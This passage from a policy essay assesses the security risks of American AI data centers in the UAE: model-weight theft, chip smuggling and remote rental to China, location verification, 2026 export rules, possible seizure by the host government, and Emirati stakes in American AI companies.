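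American sites also have disloyal employees. Thiergart cites a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents related to the company's chip designs. She adds that AI companies depend heavily on foreign staff they can't replace, and that US government clearances are too slow for the companies. A rival also wouldn't need the weights if it learned how to train a similar model. RAND warns that a thief can pick up some valuable methods from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. Most of the people who know those methods work in the United States.

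This argument is strong, but it weakens as security at home improves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has a 50 percent chance of losing its weights to thieves who never visit its foreign site, and that the site adds an independent 10 percent chance. The site raises the total risk to 55 percent, which hardly justifies a change of policy. If the company improves its defenses until the first risk is 5 percent, the same site nearly triples the total risk, from 5 to 14.5 percent. The task force hopes to make an improvement of that kind possible by 2029.

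That added risk depends on how the UAE behaves. A cooperative UAE would want to protect American weights because its supply of chips depends on American trust. The main threat would then be other countries' spies, who could try to recruit staff or plant equipment in Abu Dhabi much as they could in Texas. Stopping them would be harder in Abu Dhabi because the Americans would have to screen workers from dozens of countries and rely on foreign police to investigate suspects. But they would have the help of a government that watches its residents closely and faces few legal limits on surveillance. With American operators and serious inspections, the added risk would probably be small.

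A hostile UAE could begin preparing to steal model weights during construction, because the builder, G42, answers to the country's national security adviser. In the 1980s, the United States found that Soviet workers had built listening devices into the structure of its new embassy in Moscow. It had to replace the top floors using American workers and materials, and the building didn't open until 2000. American companies could inspect a data center in Abu Dhabi thoroughly, but they might miss devices hidden by people who had designed the building and had years to prepare.

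A government that stole weights would also need chips to run them, and the UAE has its own. If a stolen model were about as large as Llama 3.1 405B, which runs in compressed form on eight older chips, G42's 35,000 licensed chips could run more than 4,000 copies. G42's planned tracking might reveal this use if Americans could check the records independently. The July rule also allows an Emirati ministry to buy a cluster without a license, and the tracking would not cover that cluster.

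Fear of losing American chips deters theft less than it deters an open seizure, because a host that copies the weights secretly may never be caught. Using American operators and encrypting the weights during use would still make theft slower and riskier, and might stop a host unwilling to spend years on it. The only reliable protection against a determined host is for the company to load only weights it could tolerate losing.

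## Leakage of chips and computing power to China

In the part of his essay on the Gulf, Aschenbrenner mentions China only as a possible destination for stolen model weights. American officials worried at least as much about China gaining computing power, and BIS had required licenses for chips going to the UAE since 2023 largely for that reason. Smugglers could take the chips to China, Chinese companies could rent them over the internet, or an Emirati company could pass on to Chinese companies what it had learned from its American partners.

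A leak matters most if it gives China something it can't buy. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the Trump administration has let Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 case by case, though Nvidia has since stopped selling it to them. The H200 is a generation behind the Blackwell chips, such as the GB300, that G42 is allowed to buy. China can't legally buy those, so even a few thousand from Abu Dhabi would be valuable there.

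### Smuggled chips

Smuggling usually starts with a legal sale. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips, relabels them and ships them to China, according to Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The shell company then disappears. Grunewald says shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data center.

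There is a lot of evidence for this trade. Transformer cites a New York Times report of vendors openly selling H100s at a market in Shenzhen, and a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At roughly $40,000 per chip, that would be about 25,000 chips, or about 70% of the 35,000 that G42 was licensed in November 2025 to buy.

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. One of them was a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) treats his indictment as the trigger for new legislation. The charges are allegations, but they are hard to reconcile with Nvidia chief executive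 Jensen Huang's 2025 claim that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who wants to pay informers for tips about smuggling, cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks with deals above $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

Most of the well-documented smuggling routes run through Southeast Asia, but Reuters reported in January 2025, citing an unnamed source, that organized smugglers had also operated from the UAE. Dubai is a major trading hub, and BIS acknowledges in its July 2026 rule that illicit buyers might try to exploit the UAE's logistics network.

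Small trading companies seem a more likely source of smuggled chips than G42, which would have to explain any missing chips to the government that controls its future supply. BIS still requires a license for Emirati companies that aren't on its approved list, so the legal import Grunewald describes is harder to arrange in Dubai. Until November 2026, a shell company in Malaysia could usually import the same chips without a license.

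### Counting racks and locating chips

Supporters of the UAE agreements have a good answer to concerns about smuggling. David Sacks, who was advising Trump on AI, argued in June 2025 that modern AI chips come in racks that are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, so an inspector can easily check that they are still there. Nvidia sells most of its GB300s in racks of 72 chips. G42's 35,000 chips would fill about 490 racks, which one person could count in a day. The reported quota of 500,000 chips a year would add only about 7,000 racks annually.

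Counting racks doesn't show what is inside them, so inspectors would also need to check serial numbers against Nvidia's shipping records. They would have to track broken chips too, because a dishonest technician could report working chips as broken and steal them. If 5 percent of G42's chips failed in a year (an invented but plausible rate), technicians would remove 1,750 of them. But stealing chips this way would be slow, and an auditor who insisted on seeing the broken ones could stop most of it.

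The argument also depends on the chips being in a few places that inspectors can enter. The Straits Times reports that the UAE will probably spread the campus over many sites because of the Iranian attacks, and that officials are considering putting the most sensitive facilities, including those for military data, inside mountains. More sites mean more work for inspectors, but access is the bigger problem. Emirati ministries and armed forces can buy chips without a license, and neither the US nor the UAE has announced that Americans may inspect military data centers.

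Location verification would let inspectors check a chip's location remotely. Modern AI chips can prove their identity with a secret key. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply, and the server measures how long the round trip takes. A signal travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so if a server in Abu Dhabi gets the reply within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 200 kilometers. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 6,000 kilometers away, would take at least 60 milliseconds.

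A smuggler can slow a signal down but can't speed it up, so he can make a chip seem farther away than it is but not closer. To fool the server, he would have to extract the chip's key and put it in a machine nearby. According to Transformer, developers have demonstrated the technique on Nvidia's H100, and G42 has announced plans to verify the location of its own chips.

A chip that is switched off or disconnected can't reply to the landmark server, so a missing reply could mean either that the chip is broken or that it is being shipped to China. The method also conflicts somewhat with protecting model weights, because the most secure sites are cut off from outside networks. An operator could put the landmark server inside the building, but someone would then have to make sure that nobody moved it.

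### Rented computing power

A Chinese company can use chips it doesn't possess by opening an account with a cloud provider, uploading its data, training a model and downloading the weights. The chips never leave the data center, so location checks don't detect this use. If a Chinese company rented all 35,000 of G42's licensed chips, it could do as much computing in about two weeks as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

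Remote access to chips was a large gap in American export controls for years. BIS regulated chip shipments but had advised that providing computing power as a service was not subject to its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) states that Chinese companies had been renting restricted chips in third countries, including some in Southeast Asia. It does not list the UAE among these countries, and no public evidence shows that G42 has rented its licensed American chips to a Chinese company.

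Only the cloud provider is well placed to notice such a customer. It knows who opened the account and who pays the bill, and it can see when a job uses thousands of chips for weeks, as a training run does. But the customer may be a newly registered company in Dubai or Singapore that is secretly working for a Chinese one. The provider would have to find out who owns the customer, and sometimes who the customer's own customers are.

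A new Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule meant to close the gap took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally rescinded the AI diffusion rule. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau describes the new rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

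A license is now required to ship advanced AI chips to any data center that the seller knows gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's maximum speed. The limit, set by BIS, also covers companies from Macau and other arms-embargoed countries, and the subsidiaries of all these companies wherever they are. It equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and probably no more than 300 of the newer chips that G42 can buy. G42 would exceed it by renting even 1 percent of its 35,000 licensed chips to Chinese companies.

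Training Llama 3.1 405B on 750 H100s would take nearly five years, so the limit is low enough to prevent serious training at one site. BIS also counts sites together if they are linked to share work, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster across several buildings. A Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips from each of many unconnected operators, which would be useful for running models but awkward for training a large one.

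Sellers must find out how the data center checks its customers. If the operator can't or won't tell them, they have to resolve the problem before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The restriction also applies to chips already installed, so an operator that later starts serving Chinese companies above the limit needs a license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that operators already serving them have 90 days to get one. BIS also wants sellers to check whom the data center's customers are working for. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule can apply when a customer is not Chinese but is training a model for a Chinese company.

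These restrictions cover G42 and Core42, even though both can receive chips without a license. In the July rule, BIS wrote that being on its approved list does not exempt a company from the controls on dangerous uses and users in part 744 of the export regulations, which include the new restriction on remote access. A seller can therefore ship chips to G42 without a license only if it has no reason to think that G42 will rent too many of them to Chinese companies.

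BIS allows Chinese companies to rent any amount of computing for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees, provided that they use it for nothing else. This exemption could be hard to police because the same chips can train a language model, and an operator may not know when a customer has switched.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend its authority to rented computing. WilmerHale notes that BIS's support suggested the agency needed a new law. The House has passed the bill, according to Head Topics' *Trump administration restricts remote access to US AI chips*. A company challenging the November rule in court could cite the bill as evidence that Congress hadn't yet granted that authority.

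BIS also added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of their higher risk of diversion. American companies are exempt there if their suppliers file monthly reports giving the type, quantity and destination of the chips. The July rule does not require these reports for license-free chips going to approved buyers in the UAE. Holland & Knight also lists a license requirement for the UAE, with an exception for approved buyers, but this appears to continue the July arrangement.

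### G42 and Huawei

Know-how is the hardest thing to trace because it can be passed on without any hardware going missing. An engineer who has learned how to lay out a large cluster or optimize software can explain it to another company's engineers, and counting racks or checking customers would not reveal it. The American government usually has to rely on intelligence to learn of such a transfer, often years later, so most of what the public knows about G42 comes from anonymous officials.

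G42 once depended on Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications and chip company under US sanctions, for some of its technology infrastructure (Fortune, 2023, citing the New York Times). A company that supplies and maintains equipment in a data center can learn a lot about the other equipment there. In November 2023, the New York Times reported that American officials feared G42 could pass advanced American technology to Chinese companies or the Chinese government. The Decoder reported that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had raised G42's work with companies such as Huawei when Sheikh Tahnoun visited.

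G42 announced in December 2023 that it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides" (Fortune, 2023). Powers attributes the decision to secret negotiations with the Commerce Department and writes that G42 removed Huawei chips from its AI data centers.

Microsoft announced its $1.5 billion investment in G42 four months later. It said that a binding assurance agreement, developed with the US and UAE governments, would govern G42's use of the technology. The full text of the agreement is not public. Reuters reported in May 2024 that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London. This gives Microsoft a remedy outside the Emirati courts, but it would have to discover a breach and then be willing to act against a company it had invested in.

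Tarun Chhabra, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, called the investment a "positive development" in June 2024 because it had pushed out Huawei (Fortune (2024)). G42's decision to give up an established supplier for access to American technology is probably the best evidence that American leverage works on the UAE.

But the break was incomplete. According to Powers, G42's stake in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, went to Lunate, another investment company under Sheikh Tahnoun, and the UAE kept working with China on 5G networks, drones and military technology. Sheikh Tahnoun, who also oversees G42, thus kept an interest in ByteDance, which American rules are meant to keep from using G42's best chips. ByteDance is one of China's largest AI developers and would be an obvious customer for rented chips in Abu Dhabi.

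A more serious allegation appeared in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that US intelligence had learned in 2022 that G42 had given Huawei technology that China then used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. Middle East Eye notes that the newspaper relied on two sources for the Huawei claim. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, identifies the missiles as the PL-15 and PL-17. G42 called the claims "false and defamatory", according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025).

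If the report is right, military technology reached China through G42 while the company's chairman was directing the UAE's security policy. But the Financial Times did not establish that the transfer was illegal or that G42 knew how China would use the technology. The alleged transfer came before G42's promise of December 2023, so it isn't evidence that G42 broke it. Less than a month after the report appeared, the Commerce Department approved 35,000 chips for the company. Either officials doubted the intelligence, or they thought G42 had changed enough to justify the risk.

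### Congress and Nvidia

Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking by law. Eastland reports that by early December 2026, the responsible lawmakers had agreed to attach three export-control measures to the annual defense bill, which Congress had not yet passed. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism to track the location of advanced chips abroad or monitor inventories of them.

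Location tracking checks the chip itself, while an inventory system could rely on the owner's own records. A House committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea describes that version as light regulation, because it did not require companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown and let them count existing security practices toward compliance. The bill's effect on G42 would depend on which measures the Commerce Department accepted.

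Another measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centers. The White House added provisions on overseas data centers, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). If those provisions became law, the November rule might be much harder to challenge.

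A former congressman objects to all three measures in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). He voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons, and foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts. He quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association's description of chip-security mechanisms as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." The satellite case is a fair warning against making American chips too troublesome to buy, but it applies less to tracking than to bans. A buyer that keeps its chips where it promised loses little if Nvidia can confirm their location, though it may fear that the same technology could one day be used to switch the chips off.

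Nvidia's position has shifted. It had denied that diversion was happening and, according to a report cited by The Korea Times, lobbied against restrictions on Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centers. Around the start of December 2026, it announced that it would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States, which mainly rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the location of processors for US government audits. Nvidia was under heavy pressure at the time, and senators questioned Huang later that week about the company's compliance with export controls. The announcement makes it harder for the industry to argue that tracking is infeasible.

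### What the UAE's commitments cover

The UAE's promises work best against smuggling from the campus. Large racks are easy to count, G42 would be the obvious suspect if any disappeared, and it would lose far more if its chip supply were cut off than it could earn by selling a few thousand chips. Inspectors still need access and accurate shipping records, and the two governments haven't announced who will carry out the inspections. The promises do less to stop smuggling by small trading companies in Dubai, where BIS has to rely on its license requirement, its own officer and Emirati customs.

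In May 2025 the two governments promised only in general terms to check who was renting computing power, and they did not rule out Chinese customers. The November rule makes those checks legally binding and adds a number that auditors can verify. It should work reasonably well at data centers run by Microsoft or Oracle, because American prosecutors can easily reach those companies. At Core42's sites, BIS will depend on the company to find out who is behind its customers, including customers with ties to Sheikh Tahnoun's other businesses.

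These safeguards mostly do not cover know-how. G42's public promise of December 2023 concerned hardware suppliers, and its security system is designed to control access to American chips. American ownership of G42 would help somewhat, because US law also restricts what American companies and citizens may do for China's military, even when the technology is not American. Those restrictions would not apply to Lunate or to the Emirati armed forces, which can buy the same chips and still work with Chinese partners.

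## Seizure of data centers and pressure by the host government

Aschenbrenner feared that a host government might seize data centers or pressure companies, and he thought the danger of seizure would come "when the AGI race gets hot". Unlike theft and smuggling, which work best when nobody notices them, a seizure happens in full view, and pressure works only if the company knows what the host government wants.

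### The first day of a seizure

If the Emirati government decided to seize Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts while an American company was running its newest model there, soldiers could control the entrances within an hour. By evening, the government would have computing power equivalent to 180,000 to 250,000 H100s. The model would be harder to obtain, provided the company had prepared for a seizure.

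A company that encrypts its weights still has to keep the key in the machines' memory while the model runs. Staff on site or headquarters, over the network, can erase the key in seconds. Soldiers trying to capture it would therefore have to pull the staff away from their consoles and cut the outside lines at almost the same moment. Switching off the power would clear the memory, and the restarted machines would need the key from headquarters again. The company could also set the machines to erase the key after ten minutes without contact, though it would then lose service whenever its cables failed. The agreements' published terms don't require such a precaution.

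A government with the time and skill to get around these measures could probably have copied the weights in secret, so a sudden seizure is mainly a way to get chips.

The government could load an openly published model onto the chips the same week. Training its own model would take engineers, and Abu Dhabi has some. Its state-funded Technology Innovation Institute trained the Falcon models, and G42 helped build Jais, an Arabic-language model, but none of these is close to the frontier. Training a late-2026 frontier model on the site's first stage would take roughly four to six months if everything ran smoothly, but many of the foreign technicians who keep the site running would be trying to leave the country.

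### How long the chips would stay useful

After a seizure, Nvidia would stop supplying parts, but the cluster would wear out slowly. Meta attributed almost three-fifths of the interruptions in its Llama training run to its AI chips. Even on the overly pessimistic assumption that every one of those faults destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost only about 10 percent of its chips a year. Pumps, switches and power supplies also fail, but other companies besides Nvidia make them.

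Russian airlines have shown that an operator can manage for years without the manufacturer's parts. When Western sanctions ended their aircraft leases in early 2022, they kept about 400 foreign-owned planes worth around $10 billion, and the Russian government let them re-register the planes in Russia. Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts, but the airlines took some from grounded planes, bought others through third countries, and were still flying much of the fleet years later.

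Chips lose value faster than planes do, because everyone else keeps buying better ones. Stanford HAI reports that world capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a cluster that lost a tenth of its chips annually and gained none would have about 27 percent of its original share of world capacity after one year and about 7 percent after two. Nearly all of this decline comes from growth elsewhere, so the threat to withhold new chips is much more serious than the threat to withhold spare parts.

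The installed software would keep running without updates, but the operators would get no fixes for newly discovered security flaws, and American intelligence agencies would be looking for ways in. The safest response would be to disconnect the cluster from the internet. The government could then still train models on it but couldn't sell much computing to outside customers.

### Switching chips off from a distance

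American officials might want to lock a seized cluster remotely, as Ukrainians did with stolen farm machinery in 2022. Russian soldiers had taken about $5 million worth of machinery from a dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some of it ended up more than 700 miles away in Chechnya, where the thieves couldn't use it because of the lock.

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that the company's chips have no kill switches or backdoors and never should. It argues that hackers could use a built-in switch too, and that Nvidia's chips also run in medical scanners and air-traffic systems. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with a backdoor for the US government. Researchers found serious flaws in the design, and people lost confidence in it. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to resist such mechanisms. According to Transformer, it fears that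 foreign customers will stop trusting its products. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned the company about possible backdoors.

There is a good security argument against creating a single command that could stop every chip in the world. Such a command would also be of little use in Abu Dhabi, since soldiers who wanted the model weights would first cut the network lines, keeping the command from reaching the chips.

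With expiring licenses, the US government could disable chips without sending them a message. Each chip would operate only while it held a valid digital license, perhaps for 30 days at a time, and the government would only have to stop issuing renewals. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, proposed time-limited licenses of this general kind in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025). To keep using seized chips, a host government would have to defeat the lock on tens of thousands of them, or find one flaw common to them all, before the licenses expired. The drawback is that every honest customer would depend each month on the US government's willingness to renew, and a failure of the renewal system could shut down data centers that had done nothing wrong.

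Congress is considering a much weaker measure, the Chip Security Act. It would help to locate chips, but Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch. Foster will introduce a stricter bill next year that would make each advanced chip check its license before operating, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nvidia's own tracking tool covers more than 100,000 chips, as CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports, but it only verifies which chips a customer has and where they are, which Washington would already know after a seizure. Nvidia also couldn't easily add a lock to chips it has already delivered, because a government that had seized them would refuse to install the update.

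### The oil nationalizations of the 1970s

Gulf governments have taken over foreign companies' property before. In 1970 Western companies still ran most of the region's oil production under long concessions. Iraq nationalized its largest foreign-owned producer in 1972, Kuwait completed its takeover in 1975, and Saudi Arabia bought out the American owners of Aramco in steps between 1973 and 1980.

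Abu Dhabi's takeover of its oil industry was among the mildest. In 1973 the government took a quarter of its main concessions, under an agreement that would have raised its share gradually to 51 percent by the early 1980s. Instead, it raised its share to 60 percent in 1974. It left the rest to BP, Shell and their partners because it still wanted their engineers and investment. When the largest onshore concession expired in 2014, the government invited foreign companies to bid for new stakes.

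The economist Raymond Vernon described the general pattern in 1971 as an "obsolescing bargain". A foreign company is in a strong position before it invests because it can go elsewhere. Once it has drilled wells, it can't move them, and the host government can demand better terms. This applies well to the buildings, power lines and cooling systems of a gigawatt campus. It also suggests that a takeover might happen gradually and without force. G42 might ask for a larger share of the chips, then for cheaper computing, then for a role in operations, and at each step the tenants might lose less by agreeing than by leaving.

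The comparison works less well for the chips inside the buildings. An oil field can produce for decades, and by the 1970s the Gulf governments could hire the experts they needed and sell crude to almost anyone. A cluster needs new chips every few years to stay competitive, so the American side regains much of its bargaining power with each generation of chips. Iran's 1951 oil nationalization is a closer match in this respect. The British staff left, Britain organized a boycott, and Iranian oil exports nearly stopped because the government couldn't find enough tankers or buyers.

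Abu Dhabi's rulers broke the schedule they had agreed to when the market moved in their favor, but they kept their foreign partners for half a century because doing so was profitable. So a company that builds there is probably more likely to face hard renegotiation than confiscation, at least while AI remains a business.

### Permits, power and access

A host government can put pressure on a data center's operator without owning any of the facility, for example by delaying the permit for the next building, holding replacement servers at customs or refusing visas to American engineers. It can give an innocent explanation for each of these actions, which makes it hard for the US government to retaliate.

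If delays cost as much in Abu Dhabi as the Carnegie Endowment estimates they do for American data centers, delaying a gigawatt of capacity would cost its owner over $5 billion a year, or more than $400 million a month. A company facing that cost might accept a good deal of government interference to get a permit.

A power shortage would give the host government its best excuse for cutting off the data centers to put pressure on their tenants. If the finished campus uses as much as a quarter of the country's current electricity demand, as Zanon estimates, any responsible government would cut power to the data centers before the hospitals in a summer shortage, and the tenants might never know whether a particular cut was necessary.

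The UAE has used regulatory pressure to get access to data before. In August 2010 its telecommunications regulator announced that it would suspend BlackBerry email and messaging from 11 October because Emirati authorities could not monitor the encrypted traffic. Three days before the deadline, it dropped the threat and said the service now complied with its rules. Neither the regulator nor the manufacturer explained what had changed. A demand for access to an AI company's user data or model could also be settled privately.

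### The UAE's own computing capacity

A ruler can legally get much of what he might want from a seizure by waiting. If G42 kept a fifth of the chips, its share in the leaked draft, it would have about a gigawatt of capacity once the campus was full, comparable to the largest American sites operating today. Emirati ministries and the armed forces can buy more capacity without a license.

The host government could use this capacity at home for intelligence, policing and military planning. BIS has said since 2020 that it considers human rights when it reviews most license applications, but shipments that don't need a license get no such review. The general bans on dangerous end uses still apply, but they mainly cover weapons of mass destruction and military users in countries such as China, and would not restrict most domestic surveillance.

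Foreign customers of G42's "sovereign AI" keep legal control of their data but rely on G42's computing power. A government that runs its tax office or hospitals on G42's computers will be more reluctant to quarrel with Abu Dhabi. The UAE's influence over these customers would grow with the campus, and it could use that influence without interfering with an American company's chips.

American police can enter Core42's sites in New York State and Minneapolis, and American courts can freeze them, so these sites give the US government more leverage over Abu Dhabi than they give Abu Dhabi over the United States.

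### Emirati stakes in AI companies

MGX has invested in three of the leading American AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic's case is the most revealing because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained his reasoning to staff in a July 2025 memo that leaked.

Anthropic had refused Saudi money the year before. Amodei now wrote that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, although this would "enrich dictators", as The Decoder quotes him. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns*, he thought the region had more than $100 billion to invest and that Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without some of it. He wanted the deals to be purely financial, to limit the investors' influence.

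Amodei largely agreed with Aschenbrenner about where to build. In the memo, as WIRED reported it, he still opposed large training clusters in the Middle East, because an authoritarian government with a hold on the AI supply chain could use it to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies. He considered a shareholding in Anthropic much less dangerous. But he admitted that Anthropic's hope of raising money in later rounds would give the investors some soft power, and he worried that the largest sums might come with requests of the kind he opposed. He planned to see how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to such requests, and to refuse any that came.

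MGX later co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026, EnterpriseAM reports. Anthropic's October prospectus for a stock market listing names no Gulf investor, because none owns the 5 percent that would require disclosure. Existing investors expect a valuation of $1.5 trillion or more. At $1.5 trillion, a stake just under 5 percent would be worth about $75 billion, so the public can't tell whether the Gulf funds' holdings are small or very large.

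A minority shareholder without special rights can't order a company to move its clusters. Its leverage comes from the company's need for further investment, and should weaken once Anthropic can raise money from the public. No public evidence shows that MGX's investment has changed where Anthropic trains its models. OpenAI is more exposed for now, since funds in the region are reportedly discussing a share in its next financing round while it decides whether to sign a lease in Abu Dhabi. The people making these two decisions will know about both, though the decisions may be unrelated.

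### The stake in World Liberty Financial

Another Emirati investment involves the family of President Trump, who would have to order a cutoff of chips. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026), an Abu Dhabi investment vehicle backed by Sheikh Tahnoun reportedly agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The parties signed on 16 January 2025, four days before Trump took office and four months before he announced the campus. Fortune (2026) reports that Fiacc Larkin, a senior G42 executive, advises World Liberty.

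World Liberty has confirmed the investment, but its spokesman told CNN that neither Trump nor Steve Witkoff, a co-founder who became a presidential envoy, was involved in the transaction. The company calls any link to the chip decisions "100% false". The White House says that Trump's assets are in a trust managed by his children and that he has no conflict of interest. Trump told reporters, "I don't know about it" (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake*, 2026).

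The timing is suspicious but proves little. The administration had other reasons for the agreement, including Emirati investment and competition with China. Saudi Arabia's Humain received its chip approval on the same day as G42, which suggests that a stake in World Liberty wasn't required for a license. The comparison is imperfect because the Saudi sovereign fund had earlier put $2 billion into the investment firm of Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told Good Morning America that Trump might have made the same decision without the money, but that there is no way to know.

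Even if the stake had no influence on the 2025 agreements, it could weaken US threats in a later dispute. A threat to stop supplying chips deters a host government only if the government believes it, and Sheikh Tahnoun might reasonably doubt that a president would punish him while he owns nearly half of the president's family company. This is the strongest objection to the stake, because the doubt arises whether or not anyone acted improperly.

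The arrangement may not last. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and plan to investigate the administration's chip exports. A shareholder of Circle, another cryptocurrency company, has also sued, alleging that the investment violated the constitutional ban on foreign governments' payments to US officials.

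### What Washington can withhold

The UAE depends on the United States for more than Nvidia's chips. Chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approvals, and much of the software in Emirati data centers comes from Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI. The country also relies on American weapons and forces for its defense. In September 2024 it became a Major Defense Partner of the United States, a status it shares only with India. A ruler who seized a cluster would risk losing his country's main military protector.

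Seizing a data center would also put Emirati assets in the United States at risk. A one-gigawatt AI data center costs around $50 billion to build and equip, while the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, Sheikh Tahnoun's $790 billion sovereign fund, aims to hold roughly half of its money in North America. The US government can freeze such assets almost immediately. In 1979, it froze some $12 billion belonging to Iran ten days after the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran. If the Emiratis fulfill their promise to finance equally large data centers in the United States, the government could freeze those investments too.

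Export controls have worked more slowly. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company suspected of helping China get restricted chips, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Nvidia had put the company on its "no sell" list by June 2025. Lau and colleagues write that the department didn't blacklist it until 23 November 2026, after a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with it. The US would respond faster to soldiers in a data center than to suspected smuggling, but if the host government quietly interfered with permits or power, the US might respond just as slowly, or not at all.

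Abu Dhabi also has allies in Washington who would argue against a cutoff. EnterpriseAM points out that Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake both own shares in G42 and want it to keep its chips. American military bases in the UAE have become more important since the war with Iran began. AI companies are also supporting the US stock market, so a president would hesitate to antagonize one of their main investors.

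The two sides depend on each other, so an open break is unlikely. That dependence does less to prevent small demands, because neither government would risk the whole relationship over one permit or one request for data.

### Whether a democratic host would behave differently

Democracies take over foreign technology companies too. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, because it feared the owner was moving technology and production out of Europe. It used a 1952 law that didn't require a vote in parliament. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers began to run short of chips, and the Dutch minister suspended his order after seven weeks.

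American companies have also come under pressure from their own government. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* that the US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026. According to The Information, the two had been disputing the use of Anthropic's models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In November, Trump and Vice President Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. The board said it wouldn't, but reinstated him within days.

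The Dutch and American governments could be challenged publicly after they acted. The Dutch minister had to give his reasons and defend them in parliament. Anthropic could announce that it would go to court, and American senators could demand to know why the president had intervened at Nvidia. A foreign tenant in Abu Dhabi, by contrast, would have no independent parliament to appeal to, and might not dare to complain in public while its staff were in the country.

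These checks work slowly, and a government that badly wanted AGI might need only a few weeks after seizing a data center. They protect better against gradual pressure, which depends on secrecy and on the company having no one to ask for help. Aschenbrenner's exception for democratic allies is therefore reasonable, but the case for it depends less on the risk of seizure than he suggests.

A treaty could give a Gulf site some of the same protection. Estonia keeps copies of essential government databases in a data center in Luxembourg that Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission, EnterpriseAM reports. The UAE is interested in similar "digital embassies" for its own data, so it could hardly call it unreasonable for American companies to ask for the same status in Abu Dhabi. Such a status doesn't stop a crowd or an army, as the 1979 seizure of the US embassy in Tehran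 showed. But it would make any entry without permission a clear breach of the treaty, which is useful against a host that prefers to apply pressure it can deny.

### What could be undone

Aschenbrenner's claim that the harms are irreversible holds for copied weights. It applies poorly to pressure from the host government, which loses its leverage once a company can run the same work elsewhere. Some concessions would still outlast the pressure, such as showing the company's code to Emirati inspectors.

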